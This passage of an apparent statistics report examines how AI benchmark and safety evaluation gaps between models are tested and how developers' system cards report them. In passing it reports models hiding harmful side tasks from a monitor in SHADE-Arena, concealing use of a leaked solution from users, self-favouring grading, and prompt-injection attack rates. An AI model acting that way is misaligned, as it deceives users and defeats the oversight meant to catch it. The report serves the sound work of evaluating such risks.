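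Chandrahas had only the published scores of nine models on MMLU, an older benchmark with 14,042 questions. Chandrahas rebuilt a list of right and wrong answers to match each percentage, shuffled the labels for all 36 pairs of models, and applied Holm's correction. For yes-or-no scores, the label shuffle depends only on the totals, so using rebuilt lists did not affect this test. But a paired test was impossible without the real item-level results.

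Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had a corrected p-value of 0.065. Holm's method multiplies the three largest of the 36 p-values by 3, 2 and 1, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match, so the last two took the value of the first.

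These verdicts depended on the choice of correction. A z-test on the published percentages gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so each gap would have been significant on its own. All three would also have been significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method. They narrowly missed significance under Holm's correction, which required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167.

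The three gaps might well have survived a reanalysis that used item-level results. A correlation of only 0.1 between two models' results on the same questions would have been enough, and Kotawala measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbours on MMLU-Pro. Chandrahas therefore describes the count of three as an upper bound. This is right if the questions are independent, but clustering among questions increases the uncertainty in each gap. With a correlation of 0.45, a design effect of 1.8 would cancel the benefit of pairing, and Kotawala's median design effect was 1.88. We therefore can't tell from the published scores whether these neighbours differ.

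### Two sets of safety results

Few reanalyses of this kind exist for safety evaluations. Stewart and colleagues had item-level HarmBench results for 81 models but used them to study patterns of refusal, and Messing's safety analysis measured the noise in an average over four models, so neither tested a ranking. XSTest released the responses of the models it tested, so other researchers could group the prompts by template and compare those models, but no such reanalysis seems to have appeared.

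*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compared four closed models with six whose weights anyone can download, using a composite safety score. The score averages six indicators: resistance to single attacks, resistance to repeated attacks, sycophancy, privacy, and two ratings of the developer's openness to scrutiny. The closed models averaged 0.66 and the open ones 0.50. A t-test gave p = 0.031, but a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of scores, gave p = 0.070.

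A permutation test on the published scores agrees with the t-test. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten models are "closed," and seven of them produce an average gap at least as large as the real one, which gives p = 0.033. Permuting the ranks instead gives p = 0.067. The verdict changed because ranks ignore how far ahead the three best closed models were, not because a resampling-style test replaced a formula.

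The choice of indicators and models matters more. With only the four indicators of behaviour, the t-test gives p = 0.075 and the permutation test gives almost the same value. Leaving out Grok 4, the one closed model with a low score, lowers the t-test's p-value for the composite to 0.002. The permutation test cannot give a p-value that low, because nine models allow only 84 splits and the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/84, or 0.012.

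None of these p-values is strong evidence about closed and open models in general, because Ulurmak and Kurban selected the ten models by hand, took the scores from sources that used different tests, and estimated 13 of the 70 values. They present the comparison as descriptive.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) has the strongest design. It tests whether AI agents in a simulated company respect the limits of what a user may do, for example when asked to approve a payment above the requester's limit. Twelve models attempted 187 such tasks three times each, and the safety score is the share of runs without a prohibited action. Because many tasks are variants of one another, Zhao and Lin compute the intervals by resampling 71 original tasks.

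Clustering the runs widened the intervals. Seed 2.1 Turbo, the least safe model, scored 62.7%, with a clustered interval of 54.1% to 71.1%. Treating its 561 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 58.7% to 66.7%, less than half as wide. For the other models, the clustered intervals were 1.4 to 2.0 times as wide as those from the usual formula.

Zhao and Lin chose their main comparisons before running them, although they later amended parts of the analysis. The comparisons are between conditions rather than models. In one, six models received the same request, and the researchers changed only the company record that determined whether it was allowed. The models completed the action in 89.5% of allowed cases and 3.8% of forbidden ones, and the effect was significant for all six after Holm's correction. In another, the researchers reworded irrelevant details. Average success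 changed by −1.0 points, with a 90% interval of −3.3 to 1.3, which is inside the ±5-point margin they had set in advance. Only Gemini 4 met that margin when the models were considered individually.

A secondary result was more fragile. Agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the deciding record was missing and 3.5% when it explicitly forbade the action, a gap of 6.8 points (interval 1.9 to 13.0). But four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken when the record was missing. Without those tasks, the gap was 1.8 points (interval −0.7 to 4.3). The researchers singled out the four tasks after seeing the results, so the smaller gap is not a fairer estimate than the larger one, but it does show that the finding applies mainly to privacy tasks.

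The researchers did not test the ranking, but the published intervals also allow a rough check of it. In unpaired z-tests based on those intervals, 47 of the 66 pairs of models differ at the 5% level, and 37 still differ after Holm's correction. Of the 11 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, only the last, Seed 2.1 Lite and Seed 2.1 Turbo, differs before correction (p = 0.04), and none differs afterwards. A paired test would probably separate more pairs, but it would need the task-by-task results. The published data support the claim that GPT 6 Astra (99.1%) is safer on these tasks than Grok 4.7 (91.1%), but not that it is safer than Gemini 4 (98.2%).

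### Which changes altered the verdicts?

The table sorts the results by what the analyst changed. For Kotawala, it counts gaps of at least 2.8 standard errors, a stricter threshold than p < 0.05. The last row is the rough check described above.

| Change | Results | Differences before | Differences after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Mandujano Reyes, 15 pairs | 5 | 5 |
| Clustering | Pall, 66 pairs | 36 | 29 |
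| Clustering | Kotawala, 9 neighbours on MMLU-Pro | 5 | 3 |
| Multiplicity | Pall, 66 pairs, clustered | 29 | 11 |
| Multiplicity | Mandujano Reyes, 15 pairs | 5 | 3 |
| Multiplicity | Chandrahas, 8 neighbours | 8 | 5 |
| Multiplicity | Kotawala, 40 pairs on four other benchmarks | 29 | 26 |
| Multiplicity | Zhao and Lin, 66 pairs | 47 | 37 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons removed the most differences in Pall's data, but a difference that fails Holm's correction may still be real. The correction limits the chance of even one false claim in the whole table, which is stricter than necessary for a reader comparing only two models. If a developer named that pair in advance, the uncorrected p-value is the right one. But if answers to related questions are correlated, a p-value that ignores clustering is wrong for every reader.

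Kotawala's other analysis shows roughly how large a gap must be to meet the standard. It covers 40 pairs, drawn from five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four capability benchmarks. None of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the standard, even before correction. All 23 gaps above 5 points met it before correction, and 22 still did afterward. Those benchmarks have about a thousand to ten thousand questions each, so a safety evaluation with a few hundred items would need considerably larger gaps.

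Switching from a formula to resampling changed one verdict. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are 0.46 points apart. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049, but the exact (sign-flip) test gives 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval includes zero. The published figures imply that only one of the two models was correct on roughly 550 questions, and that one model led by 46. If one of those questions had gone the other way, the chi-squared test would not have found a significant difference either. On the six other pairs with gaps of 2 points or less, the formula, the exact test and the bootstrap all gave the same verdict.

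Kotawala's simulation of five tests predicts this agreement when there are hundreds of discordant items, as there are here. The choice of method matters more when there are few independent units, such as the ten programming problems in PerfArena or the nine models left after dropping Grok 4. In both cases, the exact test was more conservative.

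## How do AI developers report differences between their models?

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives error bars for many safety scores, but for none of the differences between models. Without error bars for the differences, an outside reader can usually run only an unpaired test, and often can't tell how many unrelated items a percentage is based on.

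Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November.

### Which results have error bars?

Reporting varies from one test to the next, even within this card:

| Test | Size | Error bars | Unit behind the error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 16 policy areas, seven languages; number of prompts missing | "±", undefined | missing |
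| Malicious coding requests | 61 prompts, ten runs each | none | |
| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks | none | |
| Simulated influence campaigns | 2 scenarios, eight attempts each at the hardest level | none | |
| Automated behavioural audit | about 4,100 investigations of about 2,100 scenarios | 95% interval | missing |
| Honesty under pressure | 904 prompts | 95% interval | missing |
| SHADE-Arena (hiding a harmful side task from a monitor) | 24 tasks; number of attempts varies | 95% bootstrap interval | attempts |

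Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended in 2024 that evaluators report paired differences and clustered standard errors. The card's chapters on safeguards, agents and alignment contain no paired test between models, although many of the tests used the same prompts for every model. They do contain a paired comparison within each model, which Anthropic used to look for favouritism. Each model graded the same transcripts twice, once when told that Claude had written them and once when told that another model had. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards "Claude", but the company could still call this a clear bias.

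Those chapters also don't correct for multiple comparisons. The audit scores each model on 60 measures, from sycophancy to help with weapons. If two models behaved identically, about three of the 60 would still differ at the 5% level by chance. A pair of error bars is therefore not enough to support calling a single measure "slightly elevated".

The audit's intervals may also be somewhat too narrow. Two investigator models each explored the conversation scenarios, and the card does not state whether the intervals treat their results as related. If the two investigators always agreed, the correct intervals would be up to 41% wider. The intervals also don't account for errors by Claude Mythos 5, the only judge.

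### What does "±" mean?

The card never defines the "±" in its tables of harmful requests, but one table allows a reader to work it out. On 300 prompts about election misuse, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless answer 99.67% of the time, with "± 0.66%". That rate is 299 out of 300, and the ordinary formula with a t multiplier gives

$$1.97 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.9967 \times 0.0033}{299}} \approx 0.66\%$$

In this case, at least, the margin is half the width of an ordinary 95% interval. The interval extends past 100%, a sign that the formula doesn't suit rates this extreme. Where a model scored exactly 0% or 100%, the table gives no margin, although a perfect score on 300 unrelated prompts is compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 1.2%.

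The strength of the evidence in the card's main safety comparison depends on what the ± margins represent. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of single harmful requests, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 did so for 96.34% (± 0.16%). If the margins are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, the gap of 1.67 points is 4.4 standard errors and p is about 0.00001. If they are standard errors, the gap is 2.2 standard errors and p = 0.025.

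The overall margin for Fable 5.1 is also puzzling. It is 3.5 times as wide as the ± 0.21% for the earlier Fable 5, which had a similar rate. The two models' margins are much closer in the individual policy areas where margins were published, e.g., ± 0.34% and ± 0.30% for suicide and self-harm. Fewer prompts, a different formula or a misprint could each explain the wide overall margin, and readers could rule some of these out if they knew the number of prompts.

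Another missing detail is whether the prompts in seven languages are translations of one another. If they are, each original prompt and its translations form a cluster. Accounting for such clusters nearly doubled the standard error in Miller's results for mathematics questions in ten languages.

### "Comparable" and "within the margin of error"

Anthropic's wording for a gap between models does not follow a fixed statistical rule. The table compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the share of good responses without a system prompt. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report by combining the two published margins, assuming that each margin is half the width of a 95% interval and that the two results are independent.

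| Test | Anthropic's wording | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Gap and 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | "somewhat below" recent models | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 97.09% ± 0.20 | −2.4 (−3.2 to −1.7) |
| Single requests, disordered eating | "performed comparably" | 95.69% ± 0.96 | 97.88% ± 0.66 | −2.2 (−3.4 to −1.0) |
| Conversations, child safety | "within the margin of error" | 84% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 | −5 (−13 to 3) |
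| Conversations, elections | "in line with recent models" | 90% ± 5 | 93% ± 5 | −3 (−10 to 4) |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | "comparable overall performance" | 60% ± 14 | 54% ± 14 | 6 (−14 to 26) |

The first two gaps are almost the same size, but Anthropic describes one as a decline and the other as comparable performance. On disordered eating, the share of harmful responses doubled from 2.1% to 4.3%, and the unpaired test gives p = 0.0002. Anthropic may have called the models comparable because it judged the extra harm to be minor. That is a legitimate reason, but a reader could easily mistake this judgement about severity for a statistical finding.

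The result described as "comparable" in the last row is consistent with anything from a 14-point decline to a 26-point improvement. A non-significant difference does not establish equal safety, which would have to be shown using an equivalence margin set in advance. None of the conversation tests in the table is precise enough to show equivalence within five points.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of how much scores differ by chance. They are also two forms of one model, and Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards that distinguish them. Yet Fable 5 scored 88% on the election conversations and 58% on suicide and self-harm, while Mythos 5 scored 93% and 54%. So gaps of four or five points on these tests can arise without any change in the model.

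Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, similarly describes results on election integrity as "slightly lower" than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error." This at least gives the direction of the gap as well as the uncertainty. In the Fable card, Anthropic attributes another non-significant result to "the small sample size" but doesn't report that size. The test measured how often models used a leaked solution to a coding task without telling the user, which Mythos 5.1 did in 70.1% of cases.

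Developers can also leave a result out of a card because they consider it noise. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment chapter, and the review noted that a borderline audit result on sensitive content was missing. Anthropic replied that it had omitted the result because the result was within noise. The text has to leave out some of the 60 measures, but a complete table of gaps and intervals would let readers judge those as well.

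### Why overlapping intervals can hide a difference

Readers often compare two error bars by eye and conclude that the models do not differ if the bars overlap. This rule is too strict, even for an unpaired comparison. Suppose both scores have the same standard error, and let *h* be half the width of each 95% interval. The intervals overlap whenever the gap is smaller than 2*h*. But the gap's standard error depends on the correlation *r* between the two scores, and the gap is significant at the 5% level when

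$$\text{gap} > h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Waiting until the intervals no longer overlap | 2.00 *h* |
| Unpaired test (*r* = 0) | 1.41 *h* |
| Paired test, *r* = 0.5 | 1.00 *h* |
| Paired test, *r* = 0.8 | 0.63 *h* |

The unpaired test's threshold for significance is below 2*h* because the errors in two independent scores are rarely both large and in the directions that would close the gap. Pairing lowers the threshold further. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap equal to a single model's margin of error is significant, even though each model's score lies at the edge of the other's interval.

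A paired analysis could change the child safety result, in which Mythos 5.1 scored 5 points lower than Mythos 5, with margins of 6 and 5 points. The unpaired interval for the difference includes zero, but a paired interval would exclude it if the correlation between the two models' scores were above about 0.6. The scores would have to be paired by scenario, because a language model plays the user and generates each conversation afresh from a written specification. Anthropic has the scenario-level results and could run this test without new conversations.

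When error bars show one standard error instead of a 95% interval, two bars can fail to overlap even though the difference is not statistically significant. If two such bars just touch, the unpaired p-value is 0.16, compared with 0.006 for two 95% intervals that just touch. Readers of a chart that doesn't define its bars can therefore overestimate or underestimate the evidence for a difference.

### A test that an outside reader can run

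The card reports the malicious coding results without error bars, but it gives enough detail for a rough test. Anthropic gave each model 61 requests for things like malware, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused in about 551 of 610 runs (90.3%), and Opus 5 refused in about 510 (83.6%). Anthropic published no test of this difference, so the calculation that follows is not Anthropic's.

If all 610 runs were unrelated, the two-proportion test would give

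$$z = \frac{0.0672}{\sqrt{0.870 \times 0.130 \times \frac{2}{610}}} \approx 3.5$$

and p = 0.0005. But if all ten runs of a prompt always agreed, each model would in effect have answered only 61 prompts. Replacing 610 with 61 gives z = 1.1 and p = 0.27. The published figures therefore cannot show whether Mythos 5.1 is better than Opus 5 at refusing such requests.

Prompt-by-prompt results would narrow this range and allow a paired comparison. If each model always responds to a given prompt the same way, Mythos 5.1 complies with about six prompts and Opus 5 with about ten. Even if those six are all among the ten, the discordant prompts, where only one model complies, split 4 to 0, and the exact test gives p = 0.125. If the models comply with only four prompts in common, the split is 6 to 2, with p = 0.29.

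Suppose instead that Opus 5 complied one extra time in ten on each of 41 prompts and equally often on the others. The percentages would be the same as before, but all 41 differences would have the same sign, which is practically impossible by chance. The true pattern probably lies somewhere between these cases. Anthropic could settle most of the question by reporting the paired standard error across prompts. If it were below about 3.4 percentage points, the gap would be significant by a t-test.

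The evidence for a difference in computer use is borderline. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the 112 harmful tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, equivalent to 16 and seven failures. The z-test gives p = 0.048 and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.076. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the one for Opus 5 averages runs with and without step-by-step reasoning, while Mythos 5.1 always used it. The older Mythos 5 also scored 85.71%, but an outside reader cannot tell whether both Mythos models refused the same 96 tasks.

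A large number of attempts can obscure how few scenarios a test covers. In another test, an automated attacker tried 200 times in each of 14 computer-use scenarios to hide instructions where the model would read and follow them. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times in 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic rightly treats this difference as noise, since seven successes would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time if the two models were equally vulnerable.

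The attacker succeeded in 70 attempts (2.5%) against Fable 5, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is more robust. However, the 70 successes came from only six scenarios, so a sign-flip test over scenarios would give a p-value of 0.031 at best, or 0.0625 if the two models tied in one of the six. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the totals of 70 and two make it appear.

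For the influence campaigns, the card gives only each model's median score over eight attempts. In one scenario, the medians were 29.5 out of 32 for Mythos 5.1 and 24.0 for Mythos 5, both tested in versions with reduced safety training. Anyone with the 16 individual scores could run an exact permutation test, since there are only 12,870 ways to divide them into two groups of eight. The result would apply only to that scenario.

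### Redrawing attempts or redrawing tasks

SHADE-Arena is one of the few tests for which Anthropic describes its resampling. Each model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic resamples attempts and gives all 24 tasks equal weight, so the resulting interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the choice of tasks alone contributes a standard error of about 6 points.

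The published SHADE-Arena scores are also each model's highest across several prompts. The researchers searched for prompts that made models stealthier and tested every model with each one. The highest score tends to overestimate the true rate because it favours prompts that did well by chance. If ten prompts were equally effective and their results independent, the highest score would exceed the true rate by about 1.5 standard errors on average. A confidence interval based only on the best prompt's results ignores this bias. A better bootstrap would reselect the best prompt in each resample, although that may not remove all the bias. Some of the bias cancels when models are compared, because they were all tested with the same prompts.

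METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, resamples at more levels. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR fits the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. To get an interval, METR redraws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again.

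The bootstrap works well here because the horizon comes from a fitted curve and, unlike a simple average, has no one-line formula for its standard error. Redrawing families also keeps related tasks together. The extra levels of resampling count some of the noise twice, as Indeed's simulation of repeated answers showed, so the interval will tend to be slightly too wide unless there are few families. To compare two models, an analyst should use the same redrawn families and tasks for both and record the ratio of their horizons each time, because comparing two separate intervals would discard the pairing. The horizon measures capability rather than safety, but the same procedure would suit any safety score that comes from a fitted curve.

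### Comparisons within and between developers

OpenAI also makes comparisons that readers cannot test. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra received "roughly half as many" flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence reporting this result gives neither the number of flags nor a confidence interval. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. If the models received 10 and 20 flags, an exact test would give p = 0.10, but with 100 and 200 flags, p would be well below 0.001.

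OpenAI writes in the system card for the same model that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" relative to Sol, meaning its behaviour is harder to monitor. Readers need to know how uncertain an unfavourable change like this one is as much as they do for a favourable one.

Subtracting a score in one card from a score in another is an unreliable way to fill such gaps, because evaluations change between cards. Anthropic notes that figures for older models differ from those in its earlier cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also says that developers may revise model cards to include updated evaluations. Sometimes a test was run with the wrong settings. The security company Gray Swan discovered that step-by-step reasoning had been left on in its earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking", and the Fable 5.1 card contains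 corrected results.

Sometimes the model named on a score is not the one that produced it. When a safety filter intervenes, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model. In one test of hidden instructions in coding tasks, the attack success rate was 9.26% for Fable 5.1 and 2.68% for Opus 5 with reasoning switched on. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate is the right one for a user of the whole product, but it would be misleading as a comparison of the two models, and a narrower interval would not correct that.

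In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI cautioned that the two companies had not aimed for exactly comparable tests, partly because each knew its own models better. If a company finds better settings for its own model than for a competitor's, the difference in scores will be biased, and resampling the test items cannot detect that bias.

When Anthropic reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, it includes only models that were not targets in the public competitions where Gray Swan collects the attacks. Models that were targets tend to do worse on the benchmark because people designed the attacks for them, and no choice of statistical test could correct this bias.

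### What developers could publish

Developers report less than a statistician would like partly because repeated runs are expensive, especially for agents. In one of Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity safeguards, an attacking model can call the target up to 400 times in a single session, and the company ran the evaluation eight times per model to get tighter error bars. Its alignment assessment as a whole took tens of thousands of transcripts and many days of expert time. This expense explains why intervals are wide, but not why a developer would leave out clustered or paired standard errors, which take almost no work to calculate once it has the results.

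Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold the prompts themselves. A published request for malware could help someone misuse a model, and later models might train on it. But statistical tests don't need the text, so a developer could publish a table with anonymous numbers for each item and its scenario, along with each model's result on every run. Readers could then run the cluster sign-flip test or the cluster bootstrap. If even this table reveals too much, the developer could publish only the paired gap, its clustered interval and the number of clusters.

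Under STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, developers would report some of this information, including the number of test items, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. Those details would have resolved several ambiguities in the harmful-request tables. For comparisons between models, developers would also need to report the uncertainty of the difference in scores, because readers cannot calculate it from two separate intervals when the models were tested on the same items.

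Developers can also reply that no release decision depends on a single p-value. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its judgement about misalignment on eight main claims, which cover matters such as the models' covert capabilities, known misbehaviour and safeguards that would limit the damage. The alignment chapter of the Fable card likewise combines audits with monitoring of real use and analyses of the model's internals. A borderline gap on 61 prompts would rarely change such a decision, and requiring statistical significance for every result could lead developers to ignore weak but consistent warnings. This is a good argument against using p < 0.05 as a condition for release, but it does not justify leaving out the uncertainty, because anyone who combines several kinds of evidence needs to know how much weight to give each one.
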